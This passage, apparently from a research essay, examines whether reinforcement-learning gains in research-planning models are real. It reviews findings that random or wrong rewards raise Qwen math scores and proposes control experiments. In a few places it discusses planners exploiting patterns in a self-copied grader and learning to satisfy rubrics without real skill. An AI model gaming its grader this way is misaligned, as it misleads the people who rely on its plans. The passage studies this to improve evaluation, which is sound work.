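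The mathematics results may also understate what reinforcement learning can do for research. A model learns nothing from a right-or-wrong reward when every attempt fails, but a rubric gives partial credit. A planner can learn from the difference between a plan that satisfies three rubric items and one that satisfies four, and so might gradually reach plans it would never have written before. Whether those plans are better research depends on the grader, which in ResearchPlanGen's training was a copy of the planner. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that as a reward becomes less independent of the model in training, gains depend more on the base model and on exploitable patterns in the grader.

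Reliability also matters more in research than in mathematics. A program can check 64 answers to a mathematics problem and pick the correct one, but no hospital can run 64 studies to find the good one. A planner whose share of sound plans rose from 5% to 60% would be far more useful, even if it had learned nothing new.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a model can improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, with several different rewards:

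| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to a feature of the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, and so tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse.

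In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame contamination instead. Given the first 60% of each problem in the same set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found them on artificial problems and in an OLMo model. Those gains varied widely. In one set of 16 runs, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

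Correct and random rewards may also produce similar gains for different reasons. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose, then fell as it got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

### Controls for trained research systems

Faraday, the ResearchPlanGen planners, the IdeaScientist agents and Scientist World's idea generator all started from Qwen models. These models are newer than Qwen2.5-Math, and research tasks are very different from competition mathematics, so training with random rewards may not improve them. But testing this on the smaller models would take little compute, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a standard control.

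For ResearchPlanGen, the evaluator would repeat the medical training with the same goals and number of steps, but give each plan a random score. Medical training raised the planner's score on machine-learning goals by 4.2 points. If training with random scores raised it by three points, most of that transfer would have little to do with what the grader rewarded. The evaluator would need several such runs, because Mao and colleagues' results show how misleading a single run could be. Another run could reward plans only for keeping to the word limit and including the required markers.

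Training a planner on an unrelated task, such as planning kitchen renovations, with the same kind of rubrics and grader, would test whether the research content matters. If its medical plans then improved as much as those of the planner trained on machine learning, both had probably learned to write thorough plans, or to satisfy rubrics, rather than anything specific to research.

The untrained model should also be tested with good instructions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting, which needs no training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points, about half the gain from training with correct answers. For a planner, the instructions could include the grader's general guidelines and a few good plans. Faraday was compared with a prompt-optimised Codex, so that comparison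 doesn't show how much the Qwen model that became Faraday would have improved with better instructions.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the training on a second model family. Tong and colleagues did this on a small scale by including one Llama model among their citation judges. OLMo would be especially useful because its training data is public. If an OLMo planner started using a study design after training, the evaluator could search the pretraining data for that design and check how often the base model had used it.
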